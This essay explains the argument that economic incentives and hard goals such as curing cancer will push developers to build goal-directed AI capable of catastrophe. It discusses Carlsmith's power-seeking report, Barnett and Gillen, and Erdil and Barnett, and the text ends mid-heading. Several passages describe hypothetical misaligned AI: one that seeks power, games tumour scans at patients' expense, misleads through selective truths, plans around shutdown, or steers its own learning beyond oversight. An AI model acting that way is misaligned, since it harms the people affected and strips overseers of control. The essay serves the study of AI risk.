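# The economic incentive to build ever more capable AI, and the argument that hard goals will demand it

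## The argument in outline, and the terms it uses

One argument for concern about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is economic. People badly want some things that are very hard to achieve, such as cures for the major diseases, and an AI that could achieve them would be worth a great deal to whoever built it. On this view, developers will have strong incentives to build systems so capable that they would be dangerous if they went wrong. The argument concerns only whether someone will build such systems. Researchers disagree about whether they would go wrong.

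Suppose a company wants an AI to cure pancreatic cancer. The company can describe success as a treatment that clears the tumour and leaves the patient otherwise healthy, but it cannot describe the steps, because nobody knows them. A promising compound may damage the liver, tumours may become resistant to it, the results in mice may not carry over to people, and each setback calls for a response that nobody planned. This is a *hard goal*, meaning one that people can specify only by its outcome and that meets many new and varied obstacles along the way.

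The company could pursue it with tools. A *tool* is an AI that performs a bounded function or answers questions and leaves the choice of actions to people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a tool, and the chemists who consult it still decide what to make and test. The company could instead give the project to a *goal-directed system*, or *agent*, which chooses and revises its own actions to bring about an outcome. The agent would pick the experiments, order the materials, read the results and revise its plan. The company would probably start from a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models at the time. (The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, uses the related term "frontier AI" only for general-purpose models, which excludes powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold.) To judge whether the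 model can do the job, the company might look at its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated reliability. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two days completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two days, whereas a cancer programme takes teams of people many years.

Such a programme also involves budgets, suppliers, hospitals and regulators. To handle them well, an agent needs a good model of its surroundings, which may come to include what more money or computing power would make possible and what would happen if someone switched the agent off. An agent has *strategic awareness* if its model of the world is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people and resources. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives AlphaGo as an example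 of a system without it, because AlphaGo plans moves in the board game Go but models nothing beyond the board. He calls an AI with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness an *APS system*. By advanced capabilities he means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.

Suppose the company trained its agent on how far tumours shrink in scans, and the agent pursues good scans at the expense of patients' survival. The agent is *misaligned*, meaning that it competently pursues objectives its designers did not intend. An agent that aims at a cure and picks the wrong molecule has only made a mistake. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

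In this literature's more extreme scenarios, a *catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The *danger threshold* is the level of capability at which a system, given its access, could cause a catastrophe if misaligned. Access matters because the same model might fall short of the threshold when it can only advise a chemist, but pass it once it runs laboratories and bank accounts. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people with no connection to the company responsible. Such harm is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than the person who decides on the action.

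With these terms in hand, the argument has five premises:

1. Some goals that people value highly are very hard.
2. Achieving them with AI takes general, goal-directed systems, or such systems are the cheapest route.
3. A system able to do this is past the danger threshold.
4. Building it pays for the builder, even counting the risk.
5. Nothing else stops the builder.

The conclusion is that developers will eventually build AI systems that could cause a catastrophe if misaligned.

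Any one of these steps can fail while the rest hold. A series of narrow tools might cure the cancer. An agent might excel at biology but lack the breadth of ability or the access it would need to threaten anyone. The company's lawyers might decide the liability is too large, or a government might forbid the project.

In the list, "even counting the risk" means the risk as the builder sees it, so building can benefit the builder while leaving the world as a whole worse off. "Nothing else" includes laws, treaties and the scruples of the people doing the work. Because the conclusion requires only one developer to go ahead, everyone able to build such a system would have to hold back to prevent it, not just most of them. "Eventually" sets no date, so the conclusion allows for a delay of forty years, which makes it easier to defend but less useful to anyone planning for the next five.

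### What counts as an incentive

An *incentive* here is anything that makes building a system worthwhile for its builder. There can be an incentive to build a dangerous AI that nobody wants, because the dangerous design may be the cheapest way to provide something people do want. Carlsmith gives the example of tables. If people will pay good money for tables, and the cheapest way to make them is out of flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants them to burn, and even if customers would pay more for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, the company's customers want a cure, and if the cheapest way to find one is to build a strategically aware agent, the company has an incentive to build it.

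This is a broad use of the word, and it has a consequence that counts against the argument. The incentive to make flammable tables lasts only as long as flammable wood is cheaper than the alternatives. If someone found an equally cheap wood that did not burn, the incentive would disappear, even if people liked tables as much as before. In the same way, the incentive to build dangerous agents depends on which techniques are available, so research into safer designs can weaken it.

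Sometimes, though, buyers want the hazardous property itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page on If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. In that case, a cheap substitute that wasn't agentic would not be enough to remove the incentive.

None of this yet explains why a builder who knew about the danger would carry on. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by three philosophers (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), offers several answers. Some builders may dismiss the danger even as evidence for it mounts, as some people do with climate change. Competition between companies and between governments encourages speed at the expense of safety. A system might also appear safe during development and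 become dangerous only after release, so that the builder learns of the risk too late. This last possibility fits the argument a little awkwardly, since builders cannot weigh a risk they have not seen, but it makes the conclusion more likely because such a risk will not deter them.

### The place of incentives in the wider case

The incentive argument is one step in a longer argument. Carlsmith set out the best-known version of that longer argument while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked how likely AI systems are to permanently disempower humanity by 2070, broke the question into six premises, and gave each a rough probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

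| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above |
|---|---|
| It will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but which look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and on a large scale, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
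| This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product of the six numbers is about 5 percent. In a May 2022 note he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the separate premises. He asked readers not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. The same calculation gave about 1 percent with his low estimates and about 40 percent with his high ones, and he said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

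Multiplying probabilities this way has known pitfalls, which Carlsmith also discusses. People are reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so each added premise tends to push the final number down. Five premises at 80 percent each multiply to about 33 percent, and a reader who rates the incentive argument's five premises one by one should watch for the same effect. People may also fail to properly imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true. Finally, the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. Carlsmith's example is someone who builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

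Of Carlsmith's estimates, the 80 percent is the one about incentives, and it is narrower than it looks. He assumes that there are strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities, which already includes most of the claim that valuable goals are hard. The remaining 20 percent reflects his doubt about whether the work needs planning and strategic awareness, since collections of specialised systems might do it instead. He still leans towards expecting systems with these properties because the properties are useful, current techniques may favour them, and they may arise in sophisticated systems without anyone intending it.

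The figure is also not an estimate of how likely anyone is to cross the danger threshold. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capabilities deliberately includes some weaker systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. So a person could agree with him entirely about incentives and still reject the claim that a system able to cure cancer could cause a catastrophe.

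The report's appendix contains a shorter version of the argument that leaves out the incentive premise. In that version, Carlsmith gives a 35 percent probability, down from 40, that safe systems will be much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones. He expects that without strong incentives, fewer dangerous systems would look attractive enough to deploy.

### What the argument leaves open

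If alignment turns out to be easy, all five premises can be true and the result can still be excellent. The company could build an agent that is powerful enough to do terrible harm but has no tendency to do so, and patients would recover. The argument establishes at most that alignment will matter. How hard alignment will be is a separate dispute, and Carlsmith put only 40 percent on the premise closest to the claim that it will be hard.

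A misaligned system might also do limited damage if it did not try to gain power. The usual reason for expecting it to try is that money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so systems with very different objectives would have reason to seek them. Bales and colleagues report that this idea has had a mixed reception. The philosopher Gallow, whom they discuss, examined several of the proposed sub-goals and concluded that only some are plausibly useful for a wide range of goals. Bales and colleagues add that the goals future systems actually have are what matter in the end, and that these will probably not be a random draw from all possible goals.

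Carlsmith chose the year 2070 because many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right. He notes that the main arguments do not depend on any particular date.

### Where the idea came from

The argument grew out of a disagreement about whether powerful AI would have to consist of agents. Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that advanced AI should by default resemble Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), warned that even software of this kind could come up with dangerous plans once its cognitive abilities were high enough. Gwern Branwen (2016) quoted that warning in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and added an economic argument, that agents will displace tools because they act faster and learn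 better. Regulation and fear of accidents may slow the shift, Branwen wrote, but "the pressure will always be there". Carlsmith then made the incentive a separate premise and assigned it a probability. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, started instead from the work that people will want done, science on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and argued that AI systems capable of it will by default pursue unwanted goals, with catastrophic results.

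Bostrom's book also contains a story about a hard goal. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checking programs accepted all 17 million lines of the proof.

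The proof is evidence against any claim that an AI capable of such work must run amok. The incentive argument includes only the weaker claim that the system could cause a catastrophe if misaligned, and opinion on that is divided. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, likened the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that the skill does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. A computer can check a proof line by line, but finding out whether a cancer treatment works requires giving it to patients and waiting.

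## Goals that are both valuable and hard

The argument's first premise is that some goals people value highly, such as curing cancer, are very hard to achieve. This premise needs defending because it is less obvious once "hard" has an exact meaning and the question is who would pay to achieve such a goal rather than who would like it achieved.

### What makes a goal hard

Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen start their argument from the work people will want AI to do, and they list four properties of a hard task. It has a large search space, meaning that it takes many actions and very few of the possible sequences succeed. People can specify it only by its outcome. It is novel, so the AI has to do things it did not learn in its initial training. It is also diverse, requiring a wide range of skills. They define novelty somewhat loosely, on a scale that runs from copying training data, through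 finding new strategies in Go, to inventing special relativity from scratch.

A task can be difficult without being hard in this sense. Few people can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, but long multiplication specifies every step. Go comes closer to being hard, because its search space is vast and its goal is purely an outcome. But every obstacle AlphaGo met was another position on the same board, so the task had no diversity.

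Barnett and Gillen use baking to show that dependence on the outcome comes in degrees. A cook with an exact recipe only has to carry out the steps, whereas a cook who is just asked for a cake has to work them out. Even the second cook's task isn't hard, because the search for the right steps is short and other cooks have already run into almost everything that can go wrong.

Programming tasks span most of the range of difficulty. Barnett and Gillen count relatively simple code as economically useful but not hard, and they accept that an AI can easily do such tasks and be safe. At the harder end, a programmer may have to invent a data structure for an unusual problem, or trace a fault to the hardware rather than the program. Barnett and Gillen treat difficulty as a spectrum and reserve the word "hard" for projects on roughly the scale of the Manhattan Project.

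Barnett and Gillen's admission about simple code applies more widely now than it did in 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. Not all of that code is simple, but if much of it is, a developer can earn a lot from AI without attempting a hard goal. According to Barnett and Gillen, such a system could not dramatically speed up research, because it could not design novel experiments, build theories from data or find new ways to frame a problem.

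The Manhattan Project took three years to design and produce an atomic bomb. The scientists could state the goal in a sentence, but they had to invent many of the methods. Barnett and Gillen note that these included Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling. Curing cancer is a similar goal. Thousands of people have worked on it for decades, and much of the work has to happen in sequence, because each discovery changes what is worth trying next. Hard goals also present many different kinds of obstacles. Barnett and Gillen give the example of an engineer designing a fusion rocket, who has to test the steel and, if it fails, renegotiate with the supplier or find another.

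Not all of Barnett and Gillen's examples fit so well. Much of the Human Genome Project consisted of running a known sequencing method at enormous scale. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem took great ingenuity, but it didn't require practical work such as dealing with a steel supplier. They use "powerful AI" for a program that can perform hard tasks autonomously. If a proof of that kind counts as a hard task, an AI might manage one and still lack the range of skills needed to cure cancer.

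### What a 30-fold speed-up means

Barnett and Gillen use "doing" a task to mean making people obsolete at it, or at least speeding them up dramatically. They write that an AI that made human research 30 times faster would be doing 97 percent of the work. If a project that used to take 30 hours of human labour now takes one, the AI has taken over 29 of the 30 hours, or 96.7 percent. In general, a speed-up of *s* leaves people with 1/*s* of the original work. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that scientists already report being two or three times as productive with AI. By the same formula, the AI's share of their work would be between a half and two-thirds.

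The formula measures work in hours and assumes that the AI's own working time is negligible. Barnett and Gillen infer that an AI with a 97 percent share could very likely do effectively all of the work. That doesn't follow from the arithmetic, since the remaining human time might be spent deciding what to study.

Barnett and Gillen make a better argument in an appendix, about an AI assistant that does the equivalent of four hours of human work at a time and then reports back. They calculate that at a 30-fold speed-up, the researcher has only eight minutes to make sense of each result and assign the next task. If the researcher wipes the assistant's memory between tasks, it will spend each one catching up, and the speed-up disappears. If the assistant keeps its memory, it can build up skills and plans over far longer than four hours, and the researcher's 3 percent share of the work no longer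 provides much control.

The same formula shows that speed is an imperfect measure of ability. If waiting to see how patients respond takes up a fifth of a drug project's duration, and nothing can shorten that wait, then no AI, however capable, can make the project more than five times faster. A system could therefore do all of the thinking behind a cure and still fall short of the 30-fold speedup.

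### Who would pay

Barnett and Gillen assume, without arguing for it, that people will try to use powerful AI for hard tasks. The assumption is plausible, but there is an economic incentive only if someone gains by paying to have those tasks done.

Patients and health systems are the obvious buyers, because they already spend heavily on treatments that work badly. Developers talk about this market more than any other. Amodei put biology and physical health first among five areas of benefit in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he said he began as a biologist and joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way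 to speed up medical research.

The "powerful AI" he describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) closely resembles the system in the incentive argument, and its abilities are close to what pursuing hard goals would require. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, be able to order materials and direct experiments, work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and run as millions of copies.

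The people who make these statements use them to raise money, so the statements are weak evidence of what their companies will build. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. Still, if investors believe in the cures, they are more likely to fund the systems, whether or not the cures arrive.

States have a different reason to pay. Amodei asks his readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He suggests that a competent national security official might call this the most serious threat in a century. He means it as a warning, but it also gives every government a reason to want those 50 million on its own side. In his November essay, he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Governments can fund military technology they don't expect to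 sell, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project.

AI companies may want more capable AI more than any other customer, because building a better AI is itself a hard goal. Altman thinks the most significant thing about advanced AI may be that it can speed up AI research, and he describes OpenAI as a superintelligence research company before anything else. A company that automates its own research does not have to find a buyer or wait for a clinical trial, and it keeps any advantage it gains for as long as its methods stay secret.

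### Hard goals that safety creates

People who fear powerful AI may still have a reason to help build it, because some of the things they most want are hard goals.

Alignment research, the attempt to make AI pursue the objectives its designers intend, is the clearest case. Barnett and Gillen say that to be useful for this research, an AI would have to speed up by a factor of 30 the work of building a still more powerful AI that people can trust to follow their directions and not to disempower humanity. They expect this to take new mathematics, in which each model builds on the last, as well as large experiments and software engineering at least on the scale of today's biggest models. When they wrote, their most prominent example of a group planning to use AI this way was OpenAI's Superalignment team.

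Defending against dangerous AI is another such goal. Many well-funded companies and governments want powerful AI, so one careful developer cannot prevent a careless one from releasing a misaligned system. Barnett and Gillen know of no solution that doesn't require a safe and powerful AI, such as one that detects misaligned systems and shuts them down, though they would be glad to be wrong. Amodei likewise considers AI one of the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

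If defending against dangerous AI requires powerful AI, then the danger becomes a reason to build it. This can escalate, since a system that one country builds for defence may look like a threat to its neighbours and lead them to build their own. The argument also wins over some potential critics, because a researcher who believes that only a powerful, aligned AI can stop a misaligned one has grounds to join a frontier developer rather than campaign against it.

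The motive is only as strong as the claim that these goals need powerful AI. Barnett and Gillen say they believe alignment is hard but don't argue for it at length, and they note that the rest of their case does not depend on it. In his September essay, by contrast, Amodei calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk, which is part of his case for slowing down. If he is right, researchers could make much of the progress on alignment with existing systems. An enforceable treaty could similarly replace a defensive AI, although Amodei considers a halt to development infeasible.

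### The case that ordinary work matters more

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen) argue that the excitement about breakthroughs is a mistake. They accept that using AI to automate all research and development (R&D) and nothing else would be highly valuable, probably adding at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they deny that this would be its most valuable use.

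Erdil and Barnett's evidence is American growth between 1988 and 2022, when labour productivity rose by about 1.9 percent a year. They attribute about 0.4 points of that, or roughly a fifth, to R&D. This combines the official estimate of about 0.2 points for privately funded R&D with an equal amount they add for public research. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, or giving workers more and better equipment. Much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

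They also compare elasticities, which measure the percentage rise in output when one input rises by 1 percent. The elasticity for labour is about 0.6, which they put at around five times that for R&D, so the R&D elasticity would be about 0.12. If those figures held for very large changes, ten times as much labour would roughly quadruple output, while ten times as much R&D would raise it by about a third. If research drove all the productivity growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, an assumption they reject, the R&D elasticity would still be only about 0.3, and ten times as much R&D would double output.

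Most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the company that performs it, so a developer whose AI found a cure would collect only part of the cure's value. Research also takes more than reasoning. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks, including only one of the five most important. The others call for laboratory skills, coordination with colleagues or long-running projects. These judgments are their own guesses, but if they are roughly right, an AI able to replace a medical scientist could already replace most other workers. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI companies will make more money from automating office work than from models that reason like Nobel laureates and assist researchers.

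Erdil and Barnett are also sceptical that AI companies would gain much from automating their own research. Progress in AI requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments require chips. If researchers and chips can't easily replace each other, adding more AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips soon brings little further progress. They concede that nobody has a good estimate of how easily one can replace the other.

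Erdil later co-founded Mechanize. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast episode with him, describes it as a startup dedicated to fully automating work. He therefore has a stake in his answer, as Amodei and Altman do in theirs.

One commenter in the online discussion of the article objected that past figures reflect human limits. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, scientists take decades to train, and few people are capable of the work, whereas AI might remove all these limits together. This is a fair criticism of extrapolating from past figures, but it leaves open how large the gain would be.

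*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI research will probably be among the first jobs that AI takes over. AI researchers earn high salaries, their work faces little regulation, and AI companies understand it better than any other job. It also tolerates mistakes, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. The response adds that governments under pressure from rivals will care most about research in AI, chips, cyber operations and weapons, even if automating ordinary work would do more for growth. A commenter pointed out that a cure for cancer would be worth more to humanity than its economic value. That is surely true, but the additional value creates an incentive only to the extent that someone pays for it.

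Even if Erdil and Barnett are right on every point, they have only ranked the uses of AI, and a use that ranks second can still be enormous. They themselves put American private R&D at about $1 trillion a year. The premise requires only that some hard goals be valuable enough to justify the cost of pursuing them. Their argument does weaken the idea that the wish for cures will be the main reason developers build more capable systems.

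### Peak ability and breadth

A buyer of AI may want peak ability, the hardest thing a system can do at its best, or breadth, the range of ordinary tasks it does reliably. Arms races and scientific research reward peak ability. A payroll department has no use for a system that can do difficult work but sometimes fails to pay staff.

Altman's essays describe both kinds of demand. In *Abundant Intelligence* (2025), he suggested that 10 gigawatts of computing power might let AI work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth. He wrote that nobody wants to choose between them, so the industry should build enough for both. In *Three Observations* (2025), he claimed that the value of added intelligence grows faster than exponentially, which is a claim about peak ability. In the same essay, he asked readers to imagine a million virtual software engineers who are fairly junior,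 need plenty of supervision and do not have the biggest new ideas.

Demand for breadth alone would still, to a large extent, lead to general systems. Erdil and Barnett say research requires abilities such as operating software, coordinating with people and finishing long projects, and employers want the same abilities from office staff. One system that could do most office jobs would be general, and it would have the diversity in Barnett and Gillen's definition. A collection of narrower systems might cover the same jobs if it were cheap enough to build and run. A system that did office jobs might lack novelty, however. A million of Altman's junior engineers could transform the software industry without curing any disease, and Barnett and Gillen's allowance for useful, safe AI might cover some of their work.

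Few people on either side expect development to stop there. Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will take over research after it has taken over a large share of ordinary jobs, and one of them wrote in the online discussion that AI would eventually match or surpass people in virtually every domain. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a second-hand account whose poster did not vouch for its accuracy, Erdil expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett in 10 to 15, mainly because they disagree about how hard it is to build capable agents.

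Whether anything will stop the builders depends partly on what AI automates first. If AI automates ordinary jobs first, Erdil and Barnett expect the disruption to change public opinion well before AI brings explosive growth or great advances in medicine, which would give governments time to respond. If AI companies automate their own research first, the most capable systems could arrive with much less warning.

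The evidence from 2026 does not settle which is happening. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In an October article published by Epoch AI, David Owen and Lynette Bye answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI R&D.

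## Why hard goals may require systems that plan and pursue goals

The argument's second premise is that achieving hard goals, such as curing cancer, takes an agent, or at least that an agent is the cheapest way to do it. Someone could agree that curing cancer is valuable and hard and still doubt this premise. Barnett and Gillen argue that hard goals require agents. Carlsmith defends the more cautious claim that developers will have strong incentives to build agents.

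### Obstacles that nobody can list

Since nobody can foresee what will get in the way of a hard goal, Barnett and Gillen infer that an AI able to achieve one must be able to handle problems its developers never prepared it for. The developers could try to work out a response to every possible obstacle in advance and store them all in the system. Alternatively, they could build a system that keeps track of the desired outcome and works out a response to each obstacle as it arises.

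Barnett and Gillen think that storing the responses would take far too much computation, because each one has to be worked out first. Suppose a drug project has 20 stages, and at each stage one of 50 possible problems will occur. Preparing for everything means solving 1,000 problems, of which the project will meet only 20. If the right response at each stage also depends on what went wrong earlier, there are 50 to the power of 20 possible histories, or about 10<sup>34</sup>, and no computer could go through them all. A system that works out its responses as it goes has to solve only 20 problems.

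Even with unlimited computing power, the stored list would have no entry for a kind of obstacle that nobody had thought of. A system that has stored the outcome can at least try to understand the new obstacle and find a way around it.

Barnett and Gillen then reason by induction. If an AI has overcome a hundred obstacles while pursuing a goal, it can probably overcome another similar obstacle. An AI that can build a fusion rocket must have solved many engineering problems by proposing, testing and refining designs, so it would probably solve the next such problem too. The easiest way to predict such an AI's behaviour is to ask what it is trying to achieve.

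The cost argument is weaker where obstacles recur. A company that handles ten million customer complaints a year, most of which fall into a few hundred types, is better off storing good answers, because it will use each one thousands of times. The argument therefore applies to hard goals because they are novel, and doesn't show that AI in general will become goal-directed.

A system can also store general techniques that each work on many obstacles, rather than a separate response for every one. A chemist applies a few hundred general techniques to thousands of different problems, and a model trained on much of what people have written may have learned a great many of them. It would still have to choose a technique that suits the problem, which requires some idea of the result it needs. But it might need much less planning than a system that worked out everything from scratch.

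### A formula for outcome goals

Barnett and Gillen call a goal consequentialist if its success depends only on how the world ends up and not on the route taken. They express this as a formula:

MI(a<sub>0..t</sub> ; g | s<sub>t..t+k</sub>) ≤ ε

Here *a* stands for the AI's early actions, *s* for a short run of later states of the world, and *g* for the goal. MI is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing tells an observer about another. The vertical bar means "given that the observer already knows", and ε is a small number. The formula means that someone who knows how things turned out learns almost nothing more about whether the AI achieved its goal by hearing what it did along the way. Barnett and Gillen describe *g* both as the AI's internal representation of the goal and as a variable recording whether the AI achieved it. The second is easier to calculate with.

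Suppose an AI treats a patient with either a pill or an injection, and an observer thinks the two choices are equally likely. The pill clears the tumour 80 percent of the time and the injection 40 percent of the time. If the AI's goal is to clear the tumour, hearing that it chose the pill raises the observer's estimate of success from 60 to 80 percent. Once the observer has seen a scan showing that the tumour is gone, hearing about the pill doesn't change the estimate.

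Now suppose the AI is instead following a rule to use the pill, whatever happens. The scan gives the observer only a weak clue about whether the AI obeyed, but hearing which treatment it chose tells the observer for certain. Mutual information is measured in bits, where one bit is what an observer learns from a fair coin toss.

| What counts as success | Information from hearing the AI's choice, before the scan | The same, after the scan |
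|---|---|---|
| The patient is free of the tumour | 0.12 bits | 0 bits |
| The AI used the pill | 1 bit | 0.88 bits |

The goal of clearing the tumour satisfies the formula, and the rule about the pill does not. For rules of this kind, which they call constraints, Barnett and Gillen give a mirror-image formula:

MI(s<sub>t..t+k</sub> ; c | a<sub>0..t</sub>, s<sub>0..t</sub>) ≤ ε

If you know what an AI did and in what circumstances, seeing the eventual result adds almost no information about whether it kept to a constraint. "Don't kill" is a constraint in this sense. Many problems combine constraints with goals. In chess, the rules for legal moves are constraints and checkmate is the goal.

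Barnett and Gillen expect powerful AI to have constraints as well as outcome goals, but they think the outcome goals will drive most of its problem-solving. One reason is that simple rules are easy to get around. An AI forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell them.

One weakness of the formula is that its result depends on what counts as the state of the world. If the final state includes the hospital's records, it reveals which treatment the AI chose, so the rule about the pill also passes the test. Barnett and Gillen note that the definition works better if the state includes only facts relevant to the goal, but picking out those facts requires some idea of what the goal is. The formula also doesn't measure how persistently or cleverly a system pursues its goal, so even a thermostat set to 20 degrees arguably satisfies it.

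### Learning on the job

An AI working on a hard goal will not know everything it needs at the start. Some of the missing knowledge is simple, such as how to operate a particular machine, but some has yet to be discovered, as with the Monte Carlo methods of the Manhattan Project. Barnett and Gillen argue that the AI will have to direct this learning itself, because putting a person in charge of it would slow the project too much.

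A person directing an AI's learning would have to understand the problem, know which skills it requires, and notice which of them the AI lacks. The AI is better placed to do this because it is the one trying to solve the problem. It can also be hard to see the use of a skill before acquiring it, as many students find with mathematics. And if the AI must wait for people to understand each research direction, including the dead ends, research will not go much faster than people can follow it.

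Suppose a project involves a thousand decisions about what to learn next, and each waits a day for a person's approval. The waiting would take nearly three years, about as long as the Manhattan Project. The person could approve requests without studying them and might still catch an obviously harmful one, but the AI would then effectively be directing its own learning. Barnett and Gillen think a naive attempt to keep people involved would most likely end up this way.

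The argument draws on cases from the history of science and mathematics. Researchers had noticed that some squid have unusually large nerve fibres, which allowed Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley to insert electrodes into them and work out how nerves carry signals. Newton and Leibniz linked integration to differentiation in the 17th century, but a rigorous definition of integration depended on the theory of limits, and Riemann gave such a definition in the 19th century.

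The cases show that discoveries build on one another, but a supervisor could in principle have approved each choice of what to learn next. The argument for self-directed learning is therefore about speed. Barnett and Gillen accept that for some tasks it is fine for a person to make the decisions, and that this is safer. A health service might accept a slower cure in exchange for more oversight, unless it expected a rival to find one first.

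### Usefulness, techniques and by-products

Carlsmith considers the question from the developer's perspective and gives three reasons to expect that AI with advanced capabilities will also plan and have strategic awareness (what he calls APS systems).

One reason is that planning and strategic awareness are useful. Planning with a model of the world is a powerful way to achieve a chosen result, especially in complicated, unfamiliar settings that allow little trial and error. Selling a product, running a scientific experiment and winning a war are all tasks of this kind. Strategic awareness helps a system understand what is going on, deal with people and find ways to reach its objective. Carlsmith thinks planning could help even a system that only answers questions, because it has to decide which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

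The available techniques may also favour systems that plan and pursue goals, even for work that doesn't need them. Most useful tasks may lack enough examples to train a specialised system, so the cheapest solution might be to train an agent with a broad picture of how the world works, then adapt it to each task with a little extra training. Training on large amounts of internet text also makes it difficult to keep a system ignorant of its own situation.

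The last reason is that planning may emerge as a by-product of training. A developer might train a system only to predict text, and the system might learn to plan internally because planning helps with prediction. The developer might not expect this, or even be able to tell that it had happened.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. He doesn't explain the ranking at length, but the other reasons are less secure. A reason based on available techniques holds only until someone invents better ones. The by-product reason partly depends on usefulness, since, as he points out, planning is more likely to emerge as a by-product if it is useful. He writes that he would find it a substantial comfort if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for the tasks people want done.

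He also gives a reason to distrust his own argument. Claims of the form "humans do X using Y, so an AI that does X will need Y" seem to him to have a poor track record. In 2021, he thought it was unclear whether AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft, or systems like GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, did any high-level planning, though someone might have expected an AI to need it to play StarCraft or write complex code. Similarly, self-driving cars manage with much less understanding of their surroundings than human drivers have.

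This caution weakens Carlsmith's list of useful tasks more than Barnett and Gillen's argument about obstacles. Carlsmith lists things that people do by planning and suggests that AI would benefit from planning too. Barnett and Gillen start from the number of possible obstacles and the cost of preparing for them, neither of which depends on humans. But they believe scientific obstacles are truly novel because of how those obstacles look to human scientists. Many of them might not be novel to a system that had learned all of the scientific literature.

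### What "approximately" concedes

Barnett and Gillen claim only that powerful AI will behave approximately as if it were choosing actions to bring about outcomes. They say it can have constraints, and need not choose the best actions or pursue outcomes "by any means necessary". Their claim is about behaviour, and they expect the inner workings of a trained AI to be a mess, like those of evolved animals.

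Barnett and Gillen describe two ways a system can fall short of ideal goal-directedness. It may cope with only some surprises, like a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but can't get up after a fall. It may also weigh its options badly, for instance by accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money. People have both faults and often give up, but Barnett and Gillen point out that humans are still goal-directed enough to have reshaped the world.

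These concessions make the claim easier to believe, but they also limit what follows from it. An agent that has overcome a hundred laboratory problems will probably overcome the next one. It is much less clear that it would treat a person trying to switch it off as another such problem. The argument makes it likely that the agent could plan around people, but doesn't establish whether it would tend to do so.

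### Whether the goals last

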